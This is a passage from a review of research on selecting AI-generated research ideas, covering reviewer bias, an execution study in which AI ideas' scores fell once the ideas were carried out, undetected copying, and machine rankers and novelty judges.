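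An experiment would need to vary length and detail separately, since a longer proposal may contain more information as well as more words. It should also include some ideas that have already been carried out, so that their results are known. Otherwise the experiment could show that polish raises scores but not whether polish leads reviewers to choose worse ideas.

### Ideas labelled as human or AI

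In a label experiment, everyone judges the same work, but some people are told that a human made it and others that AI did. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many such experiments in art and music. An AI label lowered people's liking for paintings and their ratings of beauty, profundity and worth. It lowered evaluations even when participants said they couldn't tell the works apart. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes five experiments with poems and stories by ChatGPT, in which thousands of readers gave lower ratings to text they thought AI had written.

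*Know Your Author* (2026) cites work by Magni, Park and Chao on evaluators of creative products as evidence of the same "AI penalty", but cautions that much of the research compares different works by people and machines. Those works may differ in quality. One likely reason for the penalty is that people value effort and assume a machine put in little.

The label's effect also depends on what it is compared with. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged a commenter's arguments under different labels. The average rating was 3.91 with a human label, 3.15 with an AI label and 3.11 with no label. These figures suggest that the human label raised ratings and the AI label did not lower them, though readers who saw no label may have suspected that a machine wrote the arguments.

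In *Creative and Strategic Capabilities*, raters were poor at telling ChatGPT's ideas from people's, but they gave lower scores to the ideas they believed came from AI. They may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have assumed that the weak ideas came from it. Only an experiment that assigns source labels at random can distinguish these explanations.

A label may also change what people do with an idea. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed more than 800 people example uses for objects such as a tyre, some of them from ChatGPT, then asked for a use of their own. Telling people which examples came from AI had no overall effect on the creativity or diversity of their ideas. It did change how closely people who considered themselves uncreative followed the AI's examples, but not people who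 considered themselves creative. When the examples were labelled, people also followed the AI more on harder objects, though the experiment used only five. Nobody rated the labelled examples, so the result doesn't contradict the art experiments.

Labeling research ideas as AI-generated matters most when the pool also contains human ideas, because a penalty applied equally to every idea doesn't change their ranking. Even an equal penalty can do harm later, when a laboratory compares the winning idea with a project proposed by one of its members. A penalty would make sense at that stage if AI ideas were worse than they look, but people's preference for human effort in art isn't evidence that they are.

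### Choosing from a long list

Fu, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI*, interviewed nine undergraduates who had spent ten weeks making songs with AI tools. The tools gave them so many options that they often felt overwhelmed, and they struggled to judge which were good. AI also shortened the preparation stage, when beginners would normally learn enough about music to choose well. The students often combined pieces of several outputs instead of picking one. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how well the students chose. Experienced researchers might also cope better than these students did.

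Psychologists have studied long lists of consumer products more rigorously. In a 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery shop. About 30% of the customers who stopped when the table had six jams bought jam, compared with 3% of those who stopped when it had 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on choice overload in 2010, the average effect was close to zero. Long lists seem to put people off only in some conditions. These experiments mostly measured whether people chose anything and how satisfied they were, whereas a laboratory needs to choose the right idea.

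The order of a list also affects what people choose, even when they are researchers. The US National Bureau of Economic Research used to email economists a weekly list of new papers in an essentially random order. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues reported in 2017 that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and citations. The economists were choosing papers to read, not ideas to work on, but someone who starts at the top of a list of 200 ideas and runs out of time will also favour the early ones.

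Stopping at the first appealing idea, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, isn't necessarily a mistake. By the selection formula with r = 0.6, a judge who reads all 200 ideas and picks the best-looking one can expect an idea 1.65 standard deviations above the pool's average. A judge who stops at the first idea that seems to belong in the top 5% reads about 20 ideas and can expect 1.24. At the Stanford reviewers' pace, that takes about 11 hours instead of 106. Setting the standard too low loses more quality. A judge who accepts the first idea that seems to be in the top quarter reads about four and can expect only 0.76.

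A judge who reads on while tired could choose a worse idea than one who stops early. Suppose the judge's r falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after the first hundred ideas because the scores become more erratic. Erratic scores include more extreme highs, so the top score will almost always go to an idea from the second hundred, with an expected quality of about 0.75. Stopping after the first hundred would have given 1.50, twice as much. Tired judges may instead give everything a middling score, in which case reading on would do less damage. In either case, a simple precaution is to spread the reading over several days and give each reader the list in a different random order.

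### What the remedies can do

Rewriting all the ideas in one style is the best-tested way to hide their source. After Si and colleagues did this, judges who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right only 50% of the time. But that small test didn't measure whether the rewriting made the judges' ratings more accurate.

Rewriting can also change the ideas. A model that polishes a vague proposal may fill in a missing step, and the proposal then gets credit for a plan its author never had, so someone has to compare the two versions, as Si did. The rewritten abstracts in Qian and colleagues' study offer some reassurance, but the study's measure compares the general content of texts and could easily miss an added step.

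Rewriting the proposals in a uniform style should help most in pools that mix human and machine ideas or good and bad writing. A pool from one model is already fairly uniform, so rewriting would change its ranking little. Shortening each proposal to its main claim, method and most likely point of failure would still save reading time.

Hiding where ideas came from removes the effect of labels, provided that readers can't guess the source. This is hard in a laboratory, because the person who prompted the model knows where the ideas came from. A colleague could mix in some human ideas and leave the labels off. Readers' scores would then show whether the AI or human ideas had an advantage without a label.

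People often propose comparing ideas in pairs as an easier alternative to scoring them. The clearest gains so far are for AI judges, such as Claude in the Stanford study and GPT-5 in Landesberg's tests. For people, the one definite benefit is that it removes differences in generosity between readers. When several readers split a pool, the ideas that go to a generous reader get higher scores, but a reader who compares two ideas is equally generous to both. With the variances from the Stanford reviews, removing these differences raises r from about 0.29 to 0.35. Subtracting each reader's average score has much the same effect and takes no extra reading, whereas a five-round tournament of 200 ideas needs 500 comparisons. Comparing pairs also doesn't give judges knowledge they lack, as the experts in Wen and colleagues' study showed.

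Setting the criteria beforehand can change people's choices, as it did when Rietzschel asked students to choose creative ideas. But the Stanford reviewers didn't agree much even with clear definitions. A fluent proposal can also score well on every criterion if reviewers judge each one only by impression. Fluent writing helps less when the questions have checkable answers, such as which existing dataset the experiment would use or which published result it would have to beat.

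## What happens when the chosen ideas are carried out

A reviewer's score for a proposal is a forecast, and the surest way to check it is to carry out the proposal. Si and colleagues took ideas that reviewers had already scored in the 2024 Stanford study, paid researchers to turn them into finished projects, and had reviewers score the ideas again. Earlier groups had carried out only one or two AI ideas each, too few for a statistical comparison.

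### How the execution study worked

Each researcher named the topics they wanted to work on and received a random idea from one of those topics, without being told whether a person or Claude had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and could publish the project as their own if they disclosed where the idea came from. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the method itself.

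Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Si and colleagues stopped one project because the idea was too vague to carry out, and report that the other 22 people left for personal reasons. If some of them really left because their ideas were going badly, the finished projects look better than the full set would have.

Fifty-eight reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, then wrote 181 reviews. Four or five reviewers read each project's paper and code, taking about 52 minutes on average. Including the reviews, each idea cost about $2,900 in fees, over a hundred times what a reviewer earned for scoring a proposal.

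### Scores before and after

The table gives average scores out of 10, with each idea counted once. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| | Human ideas: before, after | Change | AI ideas: before, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
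| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures before execution, but lower on all four afterwards. The ideation-execution gap is the drop from a proposal's scores to the finished project's, and it was significantly larger for AI ideas on every measure.

The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. If each review counts as a separate data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall. But several reviews of one project provide little evidence about AI ideas in general, and when each idea counts once, none of the differences is significant. Si and colleagues predicted a difference in the final scores when they preregistered the study, but they say they cannot confirm it.

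Neither group scored well. On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 3 is a clear rejection from a major AI conference, 4 is "Ok but not good enough", and 6 is just good enough to accept. For effectiveness, 3 means a method is mostly no better than existing ones and 5 means its results are mixed. The average AI idea scored between 3 and 5 for effectiveness.

### Did the first scores predict the later ones?

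On average, reviewers overrated the AI ideas. But someone choosing from a pool of AI ideas needs to know whether the ideas that scored higher on paper also did better when carried out. Si and colleagues give these correlations in an appendix.

| Correlation between first and later scores | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
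| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

They call the correlation weak in most cases and moderately negative for the excitement of AI ideas. The negative result is probably weak evidence, since with 24 ideas a correlation that far from zero would arise by chance about 13% of the time, and it is one of eight correlations.

The overall score matters most for selection. Combining the two groups gives a correlation of about 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.30 to 0.33. If the true correlation is 0.02, picking the top-scored of 200 ideas is almost no better than picking at random. If it is 0.33, the top-scored idea would be about 0.9 standard deviations better than average, a worthwhile gain. The study is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

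The first scores were also very noisy. Each idea had only two or three reviews on average, and by the variances from the 2024 study, the mean score from that many reviews has a correlation of only about 0.4 with the opinion that reviewers share. Even if that shared opinion had predicted the results perfectly, the correlations in the table could not have been much above 0.4. Collecting ten reviews of each idea might therefore predict results better, if the shared opinion predicts them at all, but most laboratories would collect two or three and can expect correlations like those in the table.

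All 24 AI ideas had also been picked from a much larger pool. Ideas that have passed the same selection resemble each other, which makes it harder for scores to separate them. Nobody carried out the rejected proposals, so the study cannot show whether the picks were better than the rest of the pool. One direct test would be to carry out random samples of high-ranked and low-ranked AI ideas. If the scores of finished projects have a standard deviation of about one point, as the study's significance tests imply, reliably detecting a half-point difference would take about 63 projects in each sample. The 126 projects would cost about $360,000 in fees.

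### Who picked the ideas that fell

The 2024 study had two sets of AI ideas, Claude's top picks and the ones Chenglei Si chose by hand. Si and colleagues don't say which set the 24 executed ideas came from, but the ideas' scores suggest it was Si's. The executed ideas had an average overall score of 5.38 before execution, compared with 5.32 for Si's picks and 4.83 for Claude's. A random 24 of Claude's 49 picks would average 5.38 or more well under 1% of the time. The executed ideas could also be a mixture of the two sets.

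If Si picked the ideas, the experiment tested AI generation with human selection. In that case, a researcher who knew the subject and the review form well chose from about 1,400 proposals, and the chosen ideas were no better than ideas that people had mostly written on the spot. If Claude picked them, the result would be more relevant to machine ranking.

Choosing from a large pool may explain part of the fall. Si and the reviewers probably share some mistaken tastes, such as overrating ingenious premises. If Si used those tastes to pick the best of a large pool, the chosen ideas would tend to look better than they are, and the reviewers would overrate them too. This isn't a direct case of the optimizer's curse, because the reviewers scored the ideas after Si had picked them. Each human writer submitted only one idea, so there was much less selection of this kind. If someone picked 24 ideas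 from thousands of human ones, the scores of those ideas might fall as well.

### Other reasons for the fall

Regression to the mean accounts for some of the fall. Ideas that happen to score unusually high the first time will usually score lower the second time. The executed AI ideas had started slightly above the average of the sets they could have come from, by 0.45 to 0.53 of a point on effectiveness and up to 0.46 on excitement, depending on the set. Even if all of that lead was luck, it explains at most about a quarter of the fall. The human ideas had started slightly below their average on effectiveness, so regression to the mean might have been expected to raise their scores a little.

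Reviewers may also have judged finished papers more strictly than proposals, since the human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 while their other scores hardly changed. If reviewers became stricter with the AI ideas by the same amount, that would explain about a third of the fall in the AI ideas' overall score and almost none of the fall in their other three scores.

The executors' changes explain very little of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. They made about three changes per project in both groups, mostly to datasets, models, prompts and metrics. But the AI proposals tended to include experiments that the executors didn't have the resources to run. One proposal, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", planned to have native speakers and cultural experts judge the output, which a reviewer had called a possible major contribution. The executor used a language model as the judge instead, and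 a later reviewer complained about the lack of human judges. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, and no human ideas did. When those six were left out, the AI ideas' scores fell slightly more on average.

The amount of work might matter more. People with AI ideas knew their topics somewhat better, but they spent about 94 hours on their projects, compared with 113 hours for people with human ideas. Reviewers rated the two groups equally on faithfulness to the original idea and on code quality, but rated the AI projects lower on technical soundness (4.73 against 5.38). Less effort could have caused the lower score. An idea with a flawed premise could also be hard to test well, or people may stop sooner when a method plainly isn't working.

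The most convincing explanation is that the experiments exposed weaknesses that were not apparent in the proposals. Reviewers often scored proposals on the assumption that they would work. One wrote that the success of the AI idea "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". The finished project averaged 4.0 overall. Reviewers found "Empathetic Cascading Networks" hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. A third proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

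Scoring ideas as if they will work favours bold ideas over cautious ones. Once the results come in, the scores of exciting ideas that probably won't work fall much more than those of incremental ideas that probably will. This fits the reviewers' comments in 2024 that many human ideas were incremental but likely to work. A laboratory could instead ask reviewers to rate separately how valuable an idea would be if it worked and how likely it is to work. Reviewers may still be poor at estimating the likelihood, but the person choosing can see how much a high score depends on it.

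This explanation doesn't cover the novelty scores, which also fell by a full point for the AI ideas, because an experiment can't make an idea less original. Novelty seems to have mattered a good deal to the reviewers, since changes in the overall score correlated more strongly with changes in novelty (0.81) than with changes in effectiveness (0.64). The novelty scores may have fallen because reviewers who were disappointed with a project marked it down on everything. Or some of the ideas may never have been as new as they looked, which is easier to see in a paper that has to describe its method exactly and compare it with existing methods.

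### Experts predicting which method wins

Review scores mix results with opinion. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 25 experts only which of two published methods had performed better. The experts read summaries with the results removed and spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on just 22 of the 45 pairs, although they had an average of 18.6 papers each and 68% had published on the topic they judged.

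Wen and colleagues also report a higher figure, 60.0%, for the combined accuracy of the best expert on each of the five topics. They call this a ceiling, but they picked each topic's best expert using the same answers they then scored, so luck inflates the figure. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently would be right about 69% of the time. The experts' guesses weren't fully independent, which lowers that number somewhat, but 60% is no sign that any of them had real skill.

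One likely cause is that experts give weight to features that don't predict success. Wen and colleagues selected pairs of methods in which the more mathematically complex one had performed worse, and reported that complexity often misled people. A language model can easily add equations to a proposal and polish its prose.

The same experts might do better on easier pairs. Both methods in each of these pairs were good enough to compare in a published paper, but a real pool also contains many ideas that fail outright, and experts may be able to spot those. They would then be better at screening out bad ideas than at choosing among the finalists, as Cortes and Lawrence found for conference reviewers.

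The results of the two studies are compatible with each other, and also with no skill at all in choosing ideas. A majority vote with a true accuracy of 63%, the highest plausible given 45 pairs, corresponds to an r of about 0.4 in the selection formula. The execution study allows an r of up to about 0.33 for a few reviewers' overall scores. So anyone choosing AI research ideas before carrying them out should probably assume an r of 0.3 at best, at least in language technology, and not the 0.6 that makes large pools look attractive.

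Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) on 6,000 earlier pairs, and it got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right. They also tested it on ideas from the execution study. In 33 cases, either the new idea or the existing method it was meant to beat clearly won, and the model picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the new ideas lost, because always picking the existing method would score well if most of them did.

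### Copying that reviewers missed

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested the novelty of AI ideas by asking 13 experts to assume that a document had copied from existing work and to find the source. Reviewers in the Stanford study had scored novelty along with other criteria and had no reason to suspect copying.

The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of them, all new proposals, with the Stanford group's software and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four were proposals that the Stanford group had published as examples, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5. A 4 meant that the method was largely assembled from two or three earlier papers, and a 5 meant that it matched a method from one or two earlier papers step by step. Gupta and Pruthi then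 wrote to the earlier papers' authors and asked whether they agreed.

The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or a 5. Authors confirmed 12 of these, or 24% of the 50, and most of the rest were unconfirmed because the authors couldn't be reached. The confirmed cases included two of the four example proposals from the Stanford study. One of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answer. Every step matched a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, but the parts had new names. For example, a "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". According to Gupta and Pruthi, the Stanford reviewers hadn't noticed.

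The 24% could be too high or too low. People who are told to look for copying tend to find it, and in four cases the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more. The experts also chose which three of five proposals to examine, and may have chosen the ones that looked familiar. But they had limited time and may have missed sources. With only 50 documents, the true rate of confirmed copying could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%.

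Gupta and Pruthi also had no human proposals for comparison. Many human ideas in the Stanford study combined existing techniques, and experts told to look for copying might have judged some of those to be copied too. The figure therefore shows that reviewers overlook borrowed ideas, but not that AI borrows more than people do.

For someone choosing from a pool, the main concern is the overlooked copying. If 24% of ideas are copied, a shortlist of ten would contain at least one copied idea 94% of the time, and two or three on average. A copied idea may well work, since the original did, so a judge who is good at predicting results won't necessarily reject it. If the judge selects it, the laboratory would spend a hundred hours confirming a result that was already published.

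Software can't yet detect this copying reliably. The copied proposals had passed an automated check against similar papers. To see why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write disguised versions of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copying 88.8% of the time when given both the disguised version and its source, but only 51.3% of the time when it had to find the source first. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 versions they gave it. Newer models with better search may do better, but finding the right paper among millions will probably remain the hard part, especially when the proposal uses different words for everything.

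People who know the field can find an idea's source if someone asks them to look. Checking 200 ideas would take too long, so it makes sense to check only the shortlist, and to have someone who isn't also scoring the ideas do it. It also helps to replace invented terms with standard ones first, because a reader is much more likely to remember the earlier paper after seeing "weighted adjacency matrix" than after seeing "resonance graph".

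### Does novelty come at the cost of feasibility?

In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) cite four studies, which they describe as expert studies, for the claim that more novel ideas may be less feasible when people carry them out. Two are the Stanford studies. Kong and colleagues describe the third, Ho and colleagues' *SoundnessBench*, as a test of whether AI systems can tell sound proposals from flawed ones, and report that the systems were too optimistic. In the fourth, Jiang compared a language model's grades with later publications. Of the four, only the execution study supports the claim with evidence from experts who saw the ideas carried out.

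That study doesn't measure feasibility directly, because the second review form had no score for it. The best evidence on feasibility is that executors dropped six human evaluations, which is evidence about the cost of the experiments more than about the methods.

Jiang's results are consistent with the claim, but they are weak evidence for anyone choosing ideas. Among the 100 ideas generated with the help of earlier papers, those the model graded as more novel tended to score lower for later impact (a correlation of −0.29), and those it graded as more feasible tended to score higher (0.25). Neither correlation was significant among the 100 ideas generated without that help. Jiang's impact score puts unusual ideas at a disadvantage, and the grades came from a model rather than from researchers, who might use the word "novel" more carefully.

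### Ideas change once the work begins

The execution study kept every idea fixed, which made the comparison fair, but in ordinary research ideas change as the work proceeds. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) used researchers' own accounts to reconstruct how eight research ideas developed. In one project, the researchers wanted a program to describe tables of data in sentences after seeing only a few hundred examples. Their first results showed that the program could easily learn to copy words from the table with so few examples, but not to write good sentences. So they kept the copying method and added a language model that had already learned to write. In each of the eight projects, the decisive change came from a particular result or paper.

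Li and Chen also ran a blind test with 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained a version that its authors had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge reading only the final texts rated the untested rewrite higher in ten pairs. Letting the judge search the literature didn't prevent this. With 26 pairs, the result is close to what guessing would give, but it fits the evidence that it is hard to tell from a text whether its idea has survived a test.

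If good projects usually change after the first results, testing an idea exactly as written understates what a capable group could make of it. This applies to both human and AI ideas, though perhaps not equally. A person who writes an idea often knows why each part is there and what to try if it fails. The AI proposals came with a fallback plan, but the researcher who received one had nobody to ask what the method was supposed to achieve. In an ordinary laboratory, the person who chose the idea would normally be free to change it and would have a reason for choosing it.

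## Machine screening and ranking before a person chooses

Reading 200 proposals takes one person about 106 hours, so a laboratory with that many has good reason to let a model read them first and pass on a shortlist or a ranked list. The model can score each idea, compare ideas in pairs, or apply preferences it has learned from experts. A person who sees only the shortlist can't correct the model's mistakes about the ideas it left out.

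### Scoring each idea

The simplest method is to prompt a model with a rubric and one idea, ask for a numerical score, repeat this for every idea and sort by score. Jiang graded ideas this way with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, averaging three scores from 1 to 10 for each idea.

Models tend to give ideas similar scores. Bao and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the rubric that scientists had used to rate AI ideas, and the models' ratings clustered just above the middle of the nine-point scale. Explicitly encouraging extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33. If most ideas in a pool score 6 or 7, a shortlist of ten is largely a random draw from the ideas that scored 7.

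### The Swiss system

Asking which of two ideas is better forces a choice, but comparing every pair among 200 ideas would take 19,900 comparisons. Si and colleagues therefore borrowed the Swiss system from chess, where organisers use it when there are too many players for everyone to play each other.

The better idea in each pair gets a point, and after the first round the software pairs ideas with similar scores. Five rounds take only 500 comparisons.

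Half the ideas win in each round, so about six of the 200 will finish with five points and about 31 with four, whether the model is an excellent judge or is guessing. The distribution of points is therefore no evidence that the ranking reflects the quality of the ideas.

In the Swiss system, unlike in a knockout, one loss doesn't eliminate an idea. If the best idea has a 70% chance of winning each comparison, it has a 17% chance of winning all five but a 53% chance of winning at least four. A laboratory that kept every idea with at least four wins would read about 37 ideas, with roughly even odds that the best idea was among them.

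Si and colleagues chose the number of rounds by trying the tournament on 1,200 papers submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference. After one round, the ten top-ranked papers had an average review score 0.56 higher than the ten bottom-ranked ones. The gap was 1.73 after five rounds and 1.30 after six, so they chose five. Some of the peak at five rounds is probably luck, because each group had only ten papers and about 37 papers tied for the highest tournament score.

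### Learning from experts' choices

A reward model also gives each idea a number, but it learns what the numbers should be from examples of people's choices. The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952. If a model gives idea A the number a and idea B the number b, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal numbers give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

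If a partly trained model scores idea A at 1.0 and idea B at 0.4, those scores imply a 65% chance that an expert will prefer A. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's actual choice. The loss is 0.44 if the expert chose A, but 1.04 if the expert chose B, because the model gave B only a 35% chance.

Training then moves the two numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected idea. If the expert chose B and the step size is 1, A falls by 0.65 to 0.35 and B rises by 0.65 to 1.05, so the model now gives A a 33% chance. If the expert had chosen A, A would have risen by 0.35 and B would have fallen by 0.35. Real training takes much smaller steps and adjusts the network's internal weights, so each correction also shifts the numbers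 for other ideas with similar content or wording. This lets the model score ideas that no expert has seen, but the model also picks up the experts' habits this way.

Bao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the ratings from their survey. They ranked each scientist's five ideas and paired ideas only within that ranking, so differences in how generously scientists rated did not affect the comparisons. They also added a term to the loss that grows with the gap between the two ratings, so that the model learns both which idea a scientist preferred and how strongly.

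A ranking of five ideas contains ten pairs, but the researchers trained the model on only the four pairs of neighbouring ideas, because the other six follow from those. When they included all ten, the model got about 90% of the training pairs right but fewer than 60% of new ones, which suggests that it was memorising the ideas.

### The record against human judges

In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, no prompted model matched human reviewers at judging research proposals. They took the best-rated and worst-rated quarters of their human and AI ideas and checked whether each method put them on the correct side of its own median. The best method, pairwise comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 53.3% of the time, while two halves of the reviewers agreed 56.1% of the time. Claude scored 51.7% when it graded ideas directly. GPT-4o scored 50.0% with direct grading and 45.0% with pairwise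 comparison, and The AI Scientist's automated reviewer scored 43.3%.

These differences are too small to rank the methods. All five model figures are multiples of 1/60, which suggests a test of 60 ideas. In a test that size, a method that scored 53.3% could plausibly have a true accuracy from 40% to 66%.

The drop from Claude's 71.4% on conference papers is more informative. Si and colleagues had rewritten the papers as proposals, but the original researchers had already seen their experiments work and had presumably chosen what to describe accordingly. Claude's training data also ran to April 2024, three months after the conference announced its decisions, so the model may have seen some of them. A laboratory that validates its ranker on published papers can overestimate how well it will rank untested ideas.

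Bao and colleagues ran a much larger test two years later. None of their three prompted judges correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. The best judge was a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web before answering. The table shows how often several methods picked the idea the scientist had rated higher, on pairs not used in training.

| | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
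|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork, the best ready-made reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini with web search | 43% | 41% | 55% |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 should give a pairwise accuracy of about 61%, much higher than the accuracy in the last row. The gap probably has the same two causes that Landesberg found with chatbot answers: near-tied scores, and a correlation that partly reflects agreement about which papers led to good ideas.

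The trained models clearly improved on the prompted ones. Bao and colleagues conclude that the trained models are as consistent as human peer reviewers, who agreed on 61% of pairs. That comparison is loose, because the 61% comes from reviewers of finished conference papers. A fairer benchmark would be a second specialist's ratings of the same five ideas. The reward models' figures may also understate their skill, since ideas ranked next to each other are harder to tell apart than ideas picked at random.

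### Matching taste and predicting success

A reward model trained on ratings predicts which ideas scientists will like. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.56 with a scientist's ratings, which corresponds to 69% pairwise accuracy, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with the ideas' success. If the scores contain no information about success beyond what is in the ratings, their correlation with success is about 0.56 × 0.3, or 0.17. Picking the top-scored of 200 ideas would then gain, on average, less than half a standard deviation in success over a random pick.

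The true figure could be higher, because a model trained on a person's judgments can be more accurate than that person. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that simple statistical models of clinical psychologists' diagnoses were more accurate than most of the psychologists, because a model applies the same policy every time, unlike a person. But a model can only remove errors that come from the experts' inconsistency. If biologists as a group overrate familiar ideas, a model trained on their ratings will too.

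Jiang's test with later publications suggests that a prompted judge can fail entirely to predict which ideas will succeed. Across both of Jiang's sets of ideas, 23 of the 83 that the machine judge scored above the median (28%) also scored above the median for later impact, compared with 36 of the 117 that it scored lower (31%). Keeping only the ideas the judge scored above the median would therefore not have improved the pool.

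The judge did badly on vague, ambitious proposals. It gave 8.0 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents that matched no later paper, but only 7.33 to a specific method for speeding up image generators that resembled a paper with 53 citations. Some ideas that matched no later paper may still have been good, and only one model judged the ideas.

Models can learn to predict which papers will be cited more. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one had significantly more citations. They rewarded a model whenever it picked the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. On 1,000 new pairs, their most accurate model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 81.6%. A pair counted as correct only if the model picked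 the more cited paper in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

The result held for papers from 2025, after the training period (83.1%), and for pairs that conference reviewers had scored differently (88.5%). A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics, though by less. In tests that matched papers by author and institution or by topic, training still added 8 to 12 percentage points, so the model had learned more than which subjects are fashionable.

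Finished papers are a much easier test than a pool of proposals, though, because their abstracts report results and the pairs leave out close calls. Tong and colleagues also used their judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Three other language models preferred the larger version's ideas after training to its ideas before training 81.5% of the time, but Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no researcher rated the ideas or carried them out.

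The GPT-4.1 model that Wen and colleagues trained on experimental outcomes is still the best evidence that a machine can predict results better than experts can, but that evidence covers only 45 pairs from one field.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested whether AI ideas that resemble people's later work are better than those that don't. They gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, and compared the proposals with papers from 2026. Eleven reviewers then judged 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100 for expected success, proposals that shared an idea with a 2026 paper averaged 54, other proposals averaged 47, and the papers averaged 71.

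Reviewers suspected an AI author equally often in both groups of proposals, so prejudice against machines can't explain the difference between the groups. They also rated the two groups almost identically for contribution, so by their judgment a screen that favoured proposals close to what the field was about to do would lose little. But their ratings of expected success are forecasts, and earlier tests of expert forecasts were not encouraging.

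### Novelty judgements that change with the prompt

Machines seem well suited to screening for novelty because they can compare an idea with far more papers than a person remembers. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The novel ideas came from highly rated conference submissions whose originality several reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel ones came from poorly rated submissions that reviewers had called unoriginal, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted simply to "generate a novel idea".

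Small changes to the instructions had large effects on AI judges. Telling a judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its choice on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. When Sternlicht and colleagues dropped a warning against trivial contributions, GPT-5.4's score for judging human ideas one at a time rose from 66.6 to 76.6 out of 100, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.5 to 73.9. Extra reasoning and a search for related papers helped little. Comparisons between two ideas were also less stable when one was machine-written, which matters for ranking AI-generated pools.

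A professor of computer science spent about five hours comparing 30 pairs of human and AI ideas without knowing which was which, and chose the human idea every time. The strongest pairwise machine judge had got 25 of these pairs wrong. Only one person did this, but the result suggests that the machine's errors were not close calls.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, still did well in some conditions, scoring 88.9 when it judged human and AI ideas one at a time with the original prompt. Because performance depends so much on the instructions, a laboratory that wants to use such a judge should first test it on a few dozen ideas whose novelty its members already know. The laboratory could also run two reasonable prompts and check how much the shortlists overlap.

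Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that LLM judges and human experts disagreed when comparing research questions. GPT-5.5 wrote five questions from the background papers of a published study, and judges compared them with a question reconstructed from the study itself. In 50 such cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated a GPT-5.5 question less obvious than the study's 82% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 52% of the time. One human expert preferred the study's question in 78% of the cases, and another did in 56%.

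The 82% exaggerates Gemini's preference for the generated questions. It counts a win whenever the best of five generated questions outscored the study's one question. A judge that scored all six at random, without ties, would produce a win five times in six, or 83% of the time. The experts' results are more informative because they seem to come from comparing one generated question with the study's. The experts found that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to one background paper.

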